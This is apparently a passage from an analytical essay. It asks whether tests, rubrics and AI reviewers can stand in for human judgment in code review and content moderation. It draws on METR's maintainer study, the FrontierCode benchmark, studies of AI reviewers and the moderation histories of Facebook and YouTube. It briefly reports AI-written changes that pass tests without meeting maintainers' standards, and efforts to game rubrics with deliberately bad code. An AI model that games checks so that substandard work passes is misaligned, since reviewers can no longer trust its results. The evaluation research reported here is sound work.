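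This is one developer's account of one team, but it has a plausible explanation. When human review is compulsory, an author cannot merge a change until a colleague has looked at it, whereas a team can skip a walkthrough without holding up any work. Google observes that its engineers may not read every email but tend to respond to every review. Teaching done separately from review may need to be compulsory too, and the time it takes would offset some of the time that automation saves.

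Revising the standard is harder to separate from review, because people often discover that a rule is wrong only when it gives a bad result. Written rules can also become stricter than anyone meant. One developer told Newman and colleagues that AI agents sometimes followed documented decisions "that were never intended to be that strict". Some corrections come from contributors' objections, as with the norms that people disputed in Huston's experiment. A project without human reviewers would need another way to notice when a rule needs correcting.

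It could, for example, have people judge a random sample without seeing the check's verdict. Reading 25 of 500 changes, at half an hour each, would take the calendar library's maintainer 12.5 hours. This would give the maintainer practice and show where the maintainer and the check now disagree. The sample should include declined changes, and the maintainer should discuss some of the disagreements with the volunteers concerned, because verdicts alone would not supply the volunteers' arguments.

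A trial could show whether such arrangements work as well as review. Researchers would give similar teams the same automated checks and randomly assign each team to one of three arrangements: ordinary human review, no human review, or no human review but compulsory walkthroughs, named owners and a monthly sample. After a year, they would time people as they repaired faults in code they had not written. They would also test newcomers without AI help, and record how often contributors won appeals and how often the teams changed their rules. They would need to record whether the walkthroughs took place, so that they could tell a replacement that failed from one that nobody carried out.

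If the third group did as well as the first in less time, the fourth view would be wrong about review itself, but right that someone has to provide what review used to provide. If the third group did worse despite its walkthroughs, that would be strong evidence that people learn something from having to judge real changes that they don't learn from hearing about them.

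## Code review: are objections to code that passes the tests standards or noise?

The maintainer of the calendar library declined a cache that passed all 1,200 tests. If objections like that are mostly noise, another maintainer would often have accepted the same change, and a project that merged whatever passed its tests would lose little. If they reflect a standard, maintainers should object much more to some changes than to others, for reasons their colleagues would recognise. AI agents now write enough changes that pass tests for researchers to compare test results directly with maintainers' decisions.

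### Maintainers' verdicts on AI-written changes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the most direct comparison in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, an AI model writes a code change to solve it, and an automated grader runs tests on the result.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of these projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the change was to something they would merge. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR asked them not to object to missing tests, because it had not set the models up to write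 any.

Even after a correction for noise, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the models, the success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by tests (standard error 2.7 points). Across the three projects, the gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. The tests rarely rejected valid work. Maintainers also reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid work for only one.

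Maintainers rejected some changes because they did not solve the problem or because they broke something else. Anyone can confirm these objections by running the code, so they show only that the tests were incomplete. The other objections were about code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions, and any tacit standards are probably among these. Quality mattered more as the models improved. Maintainers accepted hardly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were due to quality alone.

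### Correcting for noise

To measure the maintainers' noise, METR mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Goldberg found the same kind of inconsistency in psychologists.

METR corrected for noise in maintainers' decisions by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model's changes pass the tests on 58 of 100 problems and maintainers accept 23 of them, which matches METR's average gaps. The adjusted acceptance rate is 23 / 0.68 ≈ 34%, so the gap between tests and maintainers shrinks from 35 percentage points to 24. By this estimate, noise accounts for about a third of the original gap.

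The correction makes assumptions that a slightly more general formula brings out. Let a be the share of test-passing changes that maintainers accept, and q the share that really meet the project's standard. Let s be the chance that a maintainer accepts a change that meets the standard, and f the chance that they accept one that does not. Then

a = q·s + (1 − q)·f, so q = (a − f) / (s − f).

METR's method assumes that maintainers accept 68% of the changes that meet their standard (s = 0.68) and none of those that don't (f = 0). In the example, the acceptance rate a is 23/58 ≈ 0.397, so the share of changes that meet the standard, q, is about 58%. If maintainers also accept one in ten of the substandard changes by mistake, q falls to 51%.

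Maintainers sometimes merge changes that don't do what they were meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged AI-written changes meant to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. For 17 of the 28 fixes that came with usable tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked.

The 68% figure comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put q between 72% and 49%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Some of the rejected human changes may also have deserved rejection by today's standards, since the problems are old and projects change. In that case, s is higher than 0.68 and the AI models did worse than the adjusted score suggests. The adjusted score could also be too low, if maintainers recognised an AI model's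 style and judged it more harshly.

METR's best evidence that the objections are not just noise comes from a looser standard, which counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to something they would merge. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, so the maintainers' disagreements with earlier decisions were mostly about finishing touches. If fussiness about finishing touches also explained the rejections of AI-written changes, the looser standard should have closed most of the gap with the test scores. But the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

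The study does not show whether a second maintainer would have made the same objections. Scikit-learn had two maintainers, but METR divided the changes between them. METR also stresses that the models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually revises after comments, and that better prompting might remove many of the faults. The models are also old now, as the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

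### Maintainers' standards written down

A June 2026 benchmark tests newer models on a similar question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers write 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects. The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, much of it turning their own standards for merging into a rubric. They marked some criteria as blockers, which a change must meet to be merged. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and other changes get a weighted share of the remaining points. This avoids the problem with the *Xpertbench* formula, which let good documentation make up for a security hole.

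The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores are not comparable with METR's, because Cognition chose difficult tasks and did not report how human-written changes would score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, and the June scores probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

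In one task, Opus 4.8 had to write a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it wherever the program prints a warning. For warnings several lines long, it consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the same place. The user sees the same text either way, but the maintainer had made this a blocker because if somebody later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its output, the remaining lines will still go to the old place.

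This objection looks like a standard. It predicts a particular fault, and anyone can check the prediction by redirecting the function and seeing where the lines go. Nobody had stated it until the maintainer wrote the rubric, so it is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and a check can enforce it once it is written down. It is harder to settle whether the fault is serious enough to block a merge. Lu and colleagues do not report how often two maintainers of the same project would choose the same blockers, and Cognition has a commercial interest in a benchmark that looks demanding.

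To check that the rubrics were hard to fool, the maintainers tried to get a passing score with deliberately bad code. They also wrote valid solutions that differed from their own to see whether the rubrics would wrongly reject them. Few projects could do that much work for a single change, but it might be worthwhile for a convention that applies to hundreds of changes.

### Files that no test can check

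Some files in a software project have no tests, including instruction files, which give AI agents directions for working on the project, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. These files are ordinary prose, and no program can establish whether a sentence in them is needed. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 changes to such files in 2,246 popular projects. Only 792 of the changes (28%) received a comment that evaluated the instructions. In many of the others, reviewers discussed the accompanying code and ignored the instruction file.

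Yang and colleagues sorted the comments into 16 kinds of concern, including spelling, broken commands, contradictions, outdated content and security. The sorters did not know whether a human or an AI had written each comment. Four of the 16 kinds are broadly about whether a rule is warranted: whether it should exist, whether it is too trivial to be useful, whether it belongs in this file, and whether it addresses the right reader. One human reviewer wrote of a passage, "I don't think this does anything useful, it just lists dependencies."

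They then tested whether three AI reviewers, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, could find the 1,912 valid concerns that humans had raised on 446 changes. Each AI reviewer had the full project as it stood at the time of review. Codex found 1.3% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together, the three found 6.9%.

| Concern | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments | Human concerns recovered by the best AI reviewer |
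|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 24.6% | 5.4% | 27 of 648 (4.2%) |
| Factual accuracy | 7.8% | 2.5% | 10 of 199 (5.0%) |
| Warrant (four kinds) | 14.3% | 1.5% | 8 of 370 (2.2%) |
| Formatting | 2.8% | 19.0% | 2 of 76 (2.6%) |

Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are "structurally blind" to concerns that need human judgment. Human and AI reviewers do differ greatly in the share of their comments that address each type of issue, with humans asking what is missing or unnecessary and AI reviewers correcting the formatting.

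The recovery test is much weaker evidence for the conclusion. The AI reviewers recovered formatting concerns about as rarely as concerns about warrant, even though they mention formatting more than anything else. The test seems to measure mainly whether an AI reviewer picks the same fault that a particular human happened to pick.

The matching rule may also have lowered the scores. A human judge counted a concern as recovered only if one continuous passage in the AI's review raised the same concern in the same direction, though the wording and proposed remedy could differ. An AI reviewer that asked for clearer setup instructions might get no credit if the human reviewer had asked for one particular missing step. AI reviewers also got no credit for valid concerns that no human had raised. About a third of Codex's reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters, which left it few chances to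 match a human concern.

Another possible cause is specific to instruction files, which coding agents load as instructions to themselves. An agent reviewing one may therefore follow the rules it should be questioning. In one case, OpenCode praised an instruction file for its correct folder structure, even though the file mentioned a folder that did not exist.

The main weakness of the test is that Yang and colleagues did not ask a second person to review the same 446 changes for comparison. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed barely more often than chance before discussion, so a second maintainer might well miss most of what the first one raised. A recovery rate of 3.9% would be very poor if a second maintainer recovered 40% of the concerns, but much less poor if they recovered only 10%.

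There is some evidence that the missed concerns mattered. Among the concerns whose outcome Yang and colleagues could determine, code authors had acted on 71% of those that all three AI reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one found. But code authors may comply just to get a change merged. Yang and colleagues also used code authors' actions as one sign that a concern was valid, which raises both percentages.

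### Recovery rates on ordinary code

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces c-CRAB, a benchmark that turns human review comments into tests. For each comment, a language model writes a test that fails on the original change and passes on the corrected one. An AI reviewer then comments on the original change, a coding agent revises the code in response, and the test checks whether the revision fixed the problem the human had raised. Four AI reviewers each passed between 20% and 32% of the tests, and 41.5% of the tests were passed by at least one of them.

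Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction files having no outside test of correctness. A reviewer who suspects that a function crashes on an empty list can run it and see, but there is no such test for whether a project needs a particular sentence in its instruction file. The c-CRAB results fit this explanation, since the AI reviewers did best on faults in behaviour and unusual inputs, and worst on documentation and design. In one example, a human reviewer wanted a setting read in a particular way to match the rest of the project. A maintainer would know this convention, but nothing in the change indicated it.

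However, c-CRAB also made the task easier by selecting its cases. Zhang and colleagues cut 1,313 human comments to 234. They removed praise and conversation, but also concerns that no test could objectively verify, so many of the reviewers' tacit standards were probably gone before scoring began. Even among the remaining comments, 82% became tests that inspect the text of the code instead of running it.

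Such tests can require a specific fix. In one case, a reviewer objected to a field limited to 200 characters and asked for a field type with no limit. Claude Code also noticed the limit, but it failed the test because it suggested raising the limit to 400 or documenting it. That seems fair, because a limit of 400 only postpones the problem. But a test that checks the code for one fix could also fail a reviewer who suggested a different good one.

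Results from Meta make it harder to attribute the whole difference to outside tests. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 208 ordinary code changes in which human reviewers had found real problems. They kept only comments that a reviewer could have made from the change alone. Meta's existing AI reviewer still recovered only 3.3% of the problems, and a new one recovered 9.7%. By contrast, Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the strongest tool scored 73% to 77%.

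Rates for ordinary code therefore range from about 3% to 77%, depending on which comments the researchers kept and what they counted as a match. The lack of an outside test probably makes instruction files harder to review, but we can't tell how much harder by comparing 3.9% with 32%.

An AI reviewer with low recovery can also make useful comments. Zhang and colleagues read 92 AI comments on six changes and judged 84% useful, though most would have received no credit on the benchmark. GitHub's newer benchmark, described in *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), draws its correct answers from several sources, so it may give AI reviewers more credit for valid comments like these.

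### Who comments on design

Many programmers expect a division of labour in which machines check details and humans judge design. The c-CRAB comparison supports this, since the AI reviewers raised design, documentation and maintainability much less often than humans did. Maddila and colleagues found the opposite for design. They classified comments at Meta by theme:

| Theme | Human comments that led to changes | All AI comments | AI comments that engineers accepted |
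|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 44.4% | 25.5% | 46.1% |
| Code quality | 19.2% | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| Security | 19.1% | 2.0% | 20.1% |
| Best practices | 7.2% | 30.8% | 3.5% |
| Performance | 6.6% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Design | 3.6% | 16.2% | 3.3% |

Design made up 3.3% of the AI comments that engineers accepted and 3.6% of the human comments, which include only those that led to a code change. Design's share of all AI comments was 16.2%, but that isn't directly comparable with the human figure because it includes comments that engineers ignored.

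The last two columns roughly show which AI comments engineers found worth acting on. Dividing a theme's share of accepted comments by its share of all AI comments shows how readily engineers accepted comments on that theme compared with the average. The ratio is 3.3 / 16.2 ≈ 0.2 for design and 46.1 / 25.5 ≈ 1.8 for correctness, so engineers accepted correctness comments about nine times as readily as design comments. The ratio for security is 10, which is so high that the two samples may not be fully comparable.

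AI reviewers at Meta often commented on design, but engineers rarely acted on those comments. The comments may have been poor, as Maddila and colleagues suspect, because good design advice requires deep knowledge of the codebase. Or engineers may resist redesigning code that already works, whether the advice comes from an AI or a person. Meta's figures cannot show which explanation is right because they leave out the human design comments that engineers ignored.

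The claim that humans leave the details to machines has even less support. Nearly two-thirds of the human comments that led to changes at Meta were about correctness or security, often matters that a better test might catch. The two studies also define design differently. Zhang and colleagues mainly mean how a piece of code fits with other parts of the program, while Maddila and colleagues mean the overall architecture. Dividing the work by topic is therefore a poor guide to what a project would lose by automating review.

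Human and AI reviewers differ more clearly in how they review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Over 95% of AI comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. When humans reviewed code written by people, 31% of their opening comments were questions about what the author intended or why. Such questions serve the social purposes of review, but they also bring out context. A maintainer who asks why the calendar library needs a cache may learn that a user with 50,000 appointments has complained, and change the verdict.

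Zhong and colleagues also found that developers adopted 56.5% of the code that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of the code that AI reviewers suggested. Part of the gap reflects the AI's mistakes. In a sample of 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply, 28.7% were wrong or would have broken the program. But in another 24%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI's comment had been useful. Human reviewers also suggest code much less often, presumably when they are surer of it, and developers can ignore an AI more safely than they can ignore a maintainer who controls the merge.

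### Separating standards from noise

The objections about behaviour in these studies are the easiest to classify. When METR's maintainers found that a change did not solve the problem, they were applying a standard the tests were supposed to check. Projects can recover much of this loss with better tests.

Objections based on a project's conventions or history also look like standards when the reviewer can give a reason that others can check, as with LOG_WARNING. Automated checks omit them mostly because nobody has written them down. A rubric can include them, but someone has to notice each one first.

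Objections to a change's origin look much more like noise. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) collects changes that maintainers labelled as worthless AI output. Maintainers closed most of them without comment, and sometimes the only reason they gave was that the change looked AI-generated. This conflicts with the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, whose respondents did not treat AI authorship alone as grounds for rejection. A maintainer with hundreds of submissions may reasonably use appearance to decide what to read first, but appearance is a weak reason to reject a particular change.

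Merge rates alone cannot measure this prejudice. Davis (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, found that maintainers merged 54.4% of AI-written changes meant to improve performance and 73.3% of human ones. The two groups used similar techniques and reported checking their work about equally often. But the maintainers could often see who had written a change, and the AI-written ones may have been worse in ways Davis did not measure. METR's result is much more convincing because METR hid the source.

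It is still unclear whether objections about general code quality, or about whether a change is warranted, reflect standards or noise. Human reviewers raise these objections and code authors often act on them, but none of these studies tested whether maintainers of the same project share the standards behind them, or whether ignoring those standards does any harm.

An experiment could test whether objections to code that passes the tests reflect standards or noise. Researchers would collect changes that pass all the tests, hide who wrote them, and have three maintainers of the same project review each one separately. They would then show every objection to the maintainers who had not raised it and ask whether they agreed. Some months later, each maintainer would review a few of the same changes again.

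Asking maintainers separately whether they agree with an objection matters because a reviewer can hold a standard and still overlook a violation. If only 20% of maintainers raise an objection unprompted but 90% agree once they see it, the project has a standard that its reviewers apply inconsistently, and an automated check would probably apply it more reliably. If only half agree, the objection is either one maintainer's preference or part of a dispute that the project needs to settle before anyone automates a rule.

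Agreement would still not prove that a standard is useful, since a whole project can share a pointless habit. The researchers would therefore make two copies of the code for each objection, one with the change as submitted and one revised to meet the objection. Programmers or AI agents who did not know about the objection would do the same later tasks on both copies, and the researchers would compare the time taken and the bugs introduced. Using AI agents would make many repetitions practical, although the faults that slow agents down may differ from those that confuse people.

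The experiment would need about 700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in later bugs from 10% to 15%, if the researchers treated the groups as independent. Smaller comparisons of outcomes are easy to misread. When Meta let authors approve some of their own changes with the help of AI signals, engineers later undid 0.33% of those changes, against 0.17% of ordinary ones, but nobody traced a defect to the self-approved changes. The higher rate could reflect lost standards or the kind of team that volunteered for the trial.

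Bug counts can't test the objection that a feature isn't worth adding, because a feature nobody wants may cause no bugs and still take people time to maintain, perhaps for years. Researchers could ask maintainers to predict how many people will use each disputed feature and how much upkeep it will need, merge some of these features at random, and compare the predictions with actual use and upkeep two years later. Until somebody does this, a project that replaces its maintainer with tests cannot know whether it has lost a good judge of what is worth building or only removed an obstacle.

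## Content moderation: does a written policy decide the hard cases?

Large social media platforms have spent years writing down what their moderators should remove, and they revise the rules when a decision goes badly wrong, whereas software maintainers rarely write down what makes a change worth merging. A platform first writes a standard for people to follow and later gives it to a machine. Judgment can be lost at either step, and the history of moderation shows the two steps separately, while code review usually combines them.

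### Facebook's first rules

In 2008 Facebook's moderators had about one page of instructions. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) draws on interviews with several people who ran moderation there. The page listed things to delete, such as "Hitler and naked people", but gave no reasons. Charlotte Willner, an early moderator, recalls that most of the training came down to "Feel bad? Take it down." This approach relied on moderators and users finding roughly the same things offensive. At first they probably did, because many moderators were recent graduates in California and most users were American students.

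Then the number of posts grew, users joined from all over the world, and Facebook began hiring moderators in Dublin and Hyderabad. In 2009 Dave Willner wrote the first draft of a replacement, about 15,000 words long, so that a post would get the same verdict whoever reviewed it. He took out words that required a value judgment, because forty students told to delete racist speech would disagree about what was racist. Moderators needed features they could observe. Willner's example is that a company can tell people to delete photos of orange hats but not photos of ugly clothes.

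Moderators in any country will agree on whether a hat is orange, so they can apply a ban on orange hats consistently. But if the ban is meant to remove ugly clothes, it will miss many of them and remove some hats that look fine.

The rule for threats had the same strengths and weaknesses. Facebook's team treated a threat as credible if a post gave any three of four details (time, place, method and target). Klonick quotes examples from a contractor's leaked manual. A post about stabbing a named person at a fraternity party gives the method, target and place, so moderators must pass it to a supervisor. The manual's example of an empty threat is a promise to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve, but that also gives a method, target and time. The manual excludes it only by adding, in brackets, that the threat must not be impossible to carry out, so moderators still had to judge what was possible.

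An episode in India shows what Facebook gained from written rules. In 2010 or 2011 the company gave a group of new moderators a list of observable features that made a picture too sexual. The list ended with an instruction left over from the old approach, which was to remove anything else that felt sexual. Within a day or two the group was removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing, which Facebook allowed. Jud Hoffman, who managed global policy, called these decisions incorrect.

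The new moderators were wrong by Facebook's standard, which Klonick describes as distinctly American. Their errors seem to reflect a clash between two communities' tacit standards. They were probably not noise of the kind Goldberg found in psychologists, since the moderators may have been perfectly consistent with each other. A written rule lets a company apply one community's standard through reviewers who don't share it, which it couldn't do by relying on their gut feelings. Whether that improves the verdicts depends on whose standard ought to apply.

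Moderators never had some of the context that the rules left out. Hoffman explains that bullying usually involves a difference in power and a history between two people, and moderators could see neither. Facebook decided to remove a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and unwelcome. Hoffman is sure that some people abused this, and still doesn't know whether it was the right rule. Moderators going by gut feeling would have lacked the same context, so the rule didn't cause that loss, but by adopting it Facebook chose in advance which mistakes it would make.

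### Two verdicts that Facebook reversed

In 2016 the Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted Nick Ut's 1972 photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed the picture and suspended Egeland's account. It also removed copies posted by the editor of the newspaper *Aftenposten* and by Norway's prime minister. According to Khaosod English's *Facebook Backtracks on ‘Napalm Girl’ Censorship* (2016), Facebook at first replied that it was difficult to allow a photograph of a naked child in one case and not in others. It soon reversed its decision. In a statement quoted in DW's *Facebook reverses 'napalm girl' decision* (2016), the company called the picture "an iconic image of historical importance" and said that the value of letting people share it outweighed the value of protecting them from it.

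The rule mainly left out context. Ut's picture is important because of what happened after he took it, and someone who had never heard of it could not learn that by looking at it. The reversal also required weighing users' protection against letting them share history, whereas the rule had always put protection first.

Klonick, relying on Dave Willner, writes that Facebook had likely removed the photograph thousands of times before, and knows of no earlier case in which it restored the picture. At the time, users could not appeal the removal of a single post. Facebook reversed its decision only when a prime minister was among the people complaining.

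Facebook's first reply was more reasonable than it looked. Moderators decide in seconds, and if each of them could allow a picture of a naked child because it was historically important, some would allow pictures that harm a child. That mistake is serious enough to justify a strict rule with exceptions that only headquarters can grant. Once headquarters has approved a photograph, software can recognise copies of it.

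But that settles the matter for only one photograph. In October 2016, Facebook announced that it would leave up more of the material it would previously have removed (Fortune, 2016). Klonick quotes the new test, which covered items that people find "newsworthy, significant, or important to the public interest". To apply it, someone at Facebook again had to make the kind of value judgments that Willner had taken out seven years earlier.

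The other case began in October 2020, when a user in Brazil posted an image for a breast cancer awareness campaign to Instagram, which Facebook owned. The image showed eight photographs of symptoms with descriptions, and five of the photographs included uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post. The user appealed without success, then turned to the Oversight Board, a body that Facebook set up to review its moderation decisions.

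In this case, the written policy already gave the right answer. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* explains that Facebook's standards explicitly allowed uncovered nipples for breast cancer awareness. The classifier had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", in Portuguese, at the top of the image. A reviewer needed no outside facts to get this right, because the title, the pink background and the descriptions were all in the picture. The classifier detected a feature that usually breaks the rules but did not use the rest of the poster to interpret it.

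Facebook restored the post in December, well after the October campaign had ended. It argued that the Board did not need to consider whether a person or a machine had made the decision, because only the outcome mattered. The Board did not accept this. The way a company makes decisions affects whether it discovers its mistakes, and Facebook had learned of this one only because the Board took the case. Facebook had also acknowledged that people do not review every appeal.

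The company, now called Meta, has since improved its software's ability to find text about breast cancer in images. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that, over 30 days in early 2023, another 2,500 posts went to human reviewers instead of being removed because of this change. Some of those posts may still have broken the rules. Even so, this kind of loss is largely a technical fault, and current models that read text in images should make it much rarer. A better classifier would not have kept the napalm photograph up, because applying the rule correctly meant removing it.

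### The case for automated moderation

Facebook users flagged more than a million items a day in 2016. People upload over 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to TechRadar's *YouTube releases data on removal of rules-breaking videos*. That is 720,000 hours a day, so watching all of it once at normal speed would take 90,000 people working eight hours every day.

Software can also act sooner, because it can check a post before anyone sees it, while human moderators usually see a post only after a user has reported it. Klonick mentions a video of a murder in Cleveland that stayed on Facebook for more than an hour. In the second quarter of 2020, 42% of the videos that YouTube removed had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

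Automation also spares people some of the work. Commercial moderators are often paid little to review hundreds of items a day, many of which show violence or abuse. Platforms use a program called PhotoDNA to detect known images of child abuse. It converts a picture to greyscale, lays a grid over it and gives each square a number. These numbers form a signature that still matches if the picture is slightly altered. The program compares this signature with those of about 720,000 known illegal images. People have already judged these images, so the program only has to match them, without applying any tacit standard.

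Human moderators also exercise less judgment than the word "reviewer" suggests. By 2018 Facebook's internal rules were more than 80 pages long, and its moderators had to apply them within seconds. The company had designed the rules to keep moderators' own values out of their decisions, so much of the judgment that automation might remove was already gone. Human judgment remained in the handling of doubtful cases. Facebook often gave the same item to several moderators and sent it to a supervisor if they disagreed, and the hardest questions went to lawyers and policy staff at headquarters.

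### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube to send many of its reviewers home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* describes how the company chose to let its software remove much more, accepting that some of the videos removed would have broken no rules, rather than remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check.

The figures below are YouTube's own. Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) reported the 2019 figures. For 2020, Tubefilter (2020) reported the removals, and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* reported the appeals.

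| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Reinstated per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22 |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25 |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50 |

The first row is only a rough guide, because YouTube later corrected its appeal figures for that quarter. Between the other two quarters, removals rose by 87% and reinstatements nearly quadrupled. Appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000, so if the earlier quarter's appeals were typical, about three-quarters of the additional appeals succeeded.

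Appeals put only loose limits on how many removals were wrong. Let N be the number of removals, A the number of appeals and R the number of reinstatements. If every wrongly treated uploader appealed, the share of mistakes was

R / N = 161,000 / 11,400,000 ≈ 1.4%.

If the appealed videos were typical of all removed videos, the share was

R / A = 161,000 / 325,000 ≈ 50%.

The true figure is very probably in between. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so 50% is too high. But many uploaders never appeal, and they had less reason to after YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties that can cost an uploader their account) for videos that no person had reviewed.

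Another of YouTube's statements suggests that 1.4% is far too low an estimate of the error rate. YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear "millions of videos" that its software has flagged. With fewer reviewers, some such videos were presumably removed. If two million were, appeals corrected only about 8% of the mistakes. YouTube could have measured the error rate directly by having people review a random sample of the removed videos.

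The episode is not a fair test of how accurate the software could be, because YouTube deliberately accepted more mistakes in sensitive areas. Its removals for suspected violent extremism and danger to children more than tripled. With a stricter threshold for removal, the software would have removed fewer innocent videos but missed more harmful ones. The figures do show how much human reviewers had contributed. The software's flags were reasonable for choosing which videos people should review, but much worse for deciding which to remove.

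YouTube brought back more reviewers in September 2020. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, conceded that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". From July to September 2023, YouTube reinstated 26,483 videos, about a sixth as many as in the spring of 2020. The reviewers' return could explain the fall, but so could three years of changes to YouTube's software and policies.

YouTube says its software removes spam and copies of videos that reviewers have already rejected, while people assess most other flagged videos. It says these reviewers may keep a video that would otherwise break the rules if its purpose is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic. YouTube's lawyers learned why this matters in 2007, when the company took down an untitled video of a man being beaten, then discovered that it showed the abuse of an Egyptian protester. The company put the video back and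 added an exception to its rule on violence.

### Norms of a single community

A platform's general policy also has to cover communities that disagree about what is acceptable. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied 2.8 million comments that volunteer moderators had removed from 100 large Reddit communities over ten months. They found some norms that nearly all the communities shared, such as those against racist abuse and personal attacks. Other norms applied only in a group of similar communities or in a single one.

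A site can fairly easily write a general policy covering the norms its communities share. Local norms are harder to cover because the same comment may be welcome in one community and unacceptable in another. Suppose a forum for historians removes jokes and a forum for film fans enjoys them. No single site-wide rule on jokes would suit both. The site could write a separate rule for each community, but it would need thousands, and somebody would have to notice whenever a community's norms changed. A rule that comments must suit the community would apply everywhere, but an outsider couldn't work out from it which comments are allowed.

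This is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. Moderators pick up the norms by taking part in the community, and newcomers learn them partly by having comments removed. A classifier trained on one community's removals could learn some of these norms if it had enough examples, but it would need retraining as the community changed.

Reddit can leave such norms to local moderators because its communities have boundaries. Facebook considered regional rules and gave up on them. Willner told Klonick that there are no "places" on Facebook, only people of different nationalities meeting in shared spaces. If a Greek user insults Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and a Turkish user reports it, it isn't obvious that either country's norms should apply. A single written policy may be the only workable option in such cases, but it overrides local standards.

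### Language models and vague policies

Earlier moderation software learned from labelled examples or matched known images. An LLM judge can read the policy, including vague terms such as "hate speech", and platforms now routinely use language models this way. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that this creates a hidden problem. A vague term may have several reasonable readings, but a model that must return a verdict has to settle on one. They call this ambiguity collapse when it bypasses the people who would normally argue about the meaning.

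The words in a written policy can be unclear in two ways. A word can have several separate meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a definition can choose between them. A word can also have borderline cases, which a definition does not remove. In Hart's example, a rule bans vehicles from a park, and it is unclear whether a bicycle counts. Some posts fit two categories equally well and others fit none, but an automated check gives each one a definite label, so nobody reading the results can tell which were close calls.

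One objection is that human moderators also have to remove a post or leave it up. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions settle what vague terms mean all the time. They reply that models do it on a larger scale, that people tend to treat a model's answer as final, and that institutions have procedures that let others challenge a reading. Only the last point is persuasive for content moderation, because Facebook's written rules already applied to everyone on the site and its users had to treat most human moderators' verdicts as final too.

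Disagreement among moderators used to be a sign that a rule might be unclear. When two of them gave a post different verdicts, a supervisor reviewed it, and the policy team might eventually change the rule. A single model that applies one interpretation of "hate speech" to every post produces no such disagreements, even on posts that divide human labellers, so the policy looks clearer than it is.

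Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite two studies in which different models had different implicit definitions of hate speech, so a platform that switches model suppliers may change its policy without meaning to. They also discuss an experiment by He and others in which several independently trained models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. In 85% of the scenarios, the models disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit.

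Gur-Arieh and colleagues see such disagreement as a sign that reasonable people could disagree, and would worry even if all the models agreed, whereas He and colleagues treat it as inconsistency and try to reduce it by rewriting the principles. Both may be right about different cases. If people who see the competing readings quickly choose the same one, the policy was badly worded, but if they remain divided, clearer wording would only select one of the readings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* is a conceptual paper and does not measure how often each happens in moderation.

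In some respects a language model should do better than the moderators it replaces. Its training data includes accounts of the Vietnam War, so it would probably recognise Ut's photograph and could apply an exception for images of historical importance, which a moderator with a few seconds and no knowledge of the picture could not do. But a model given only a reported post still has no information about the history between a bully and a victim.

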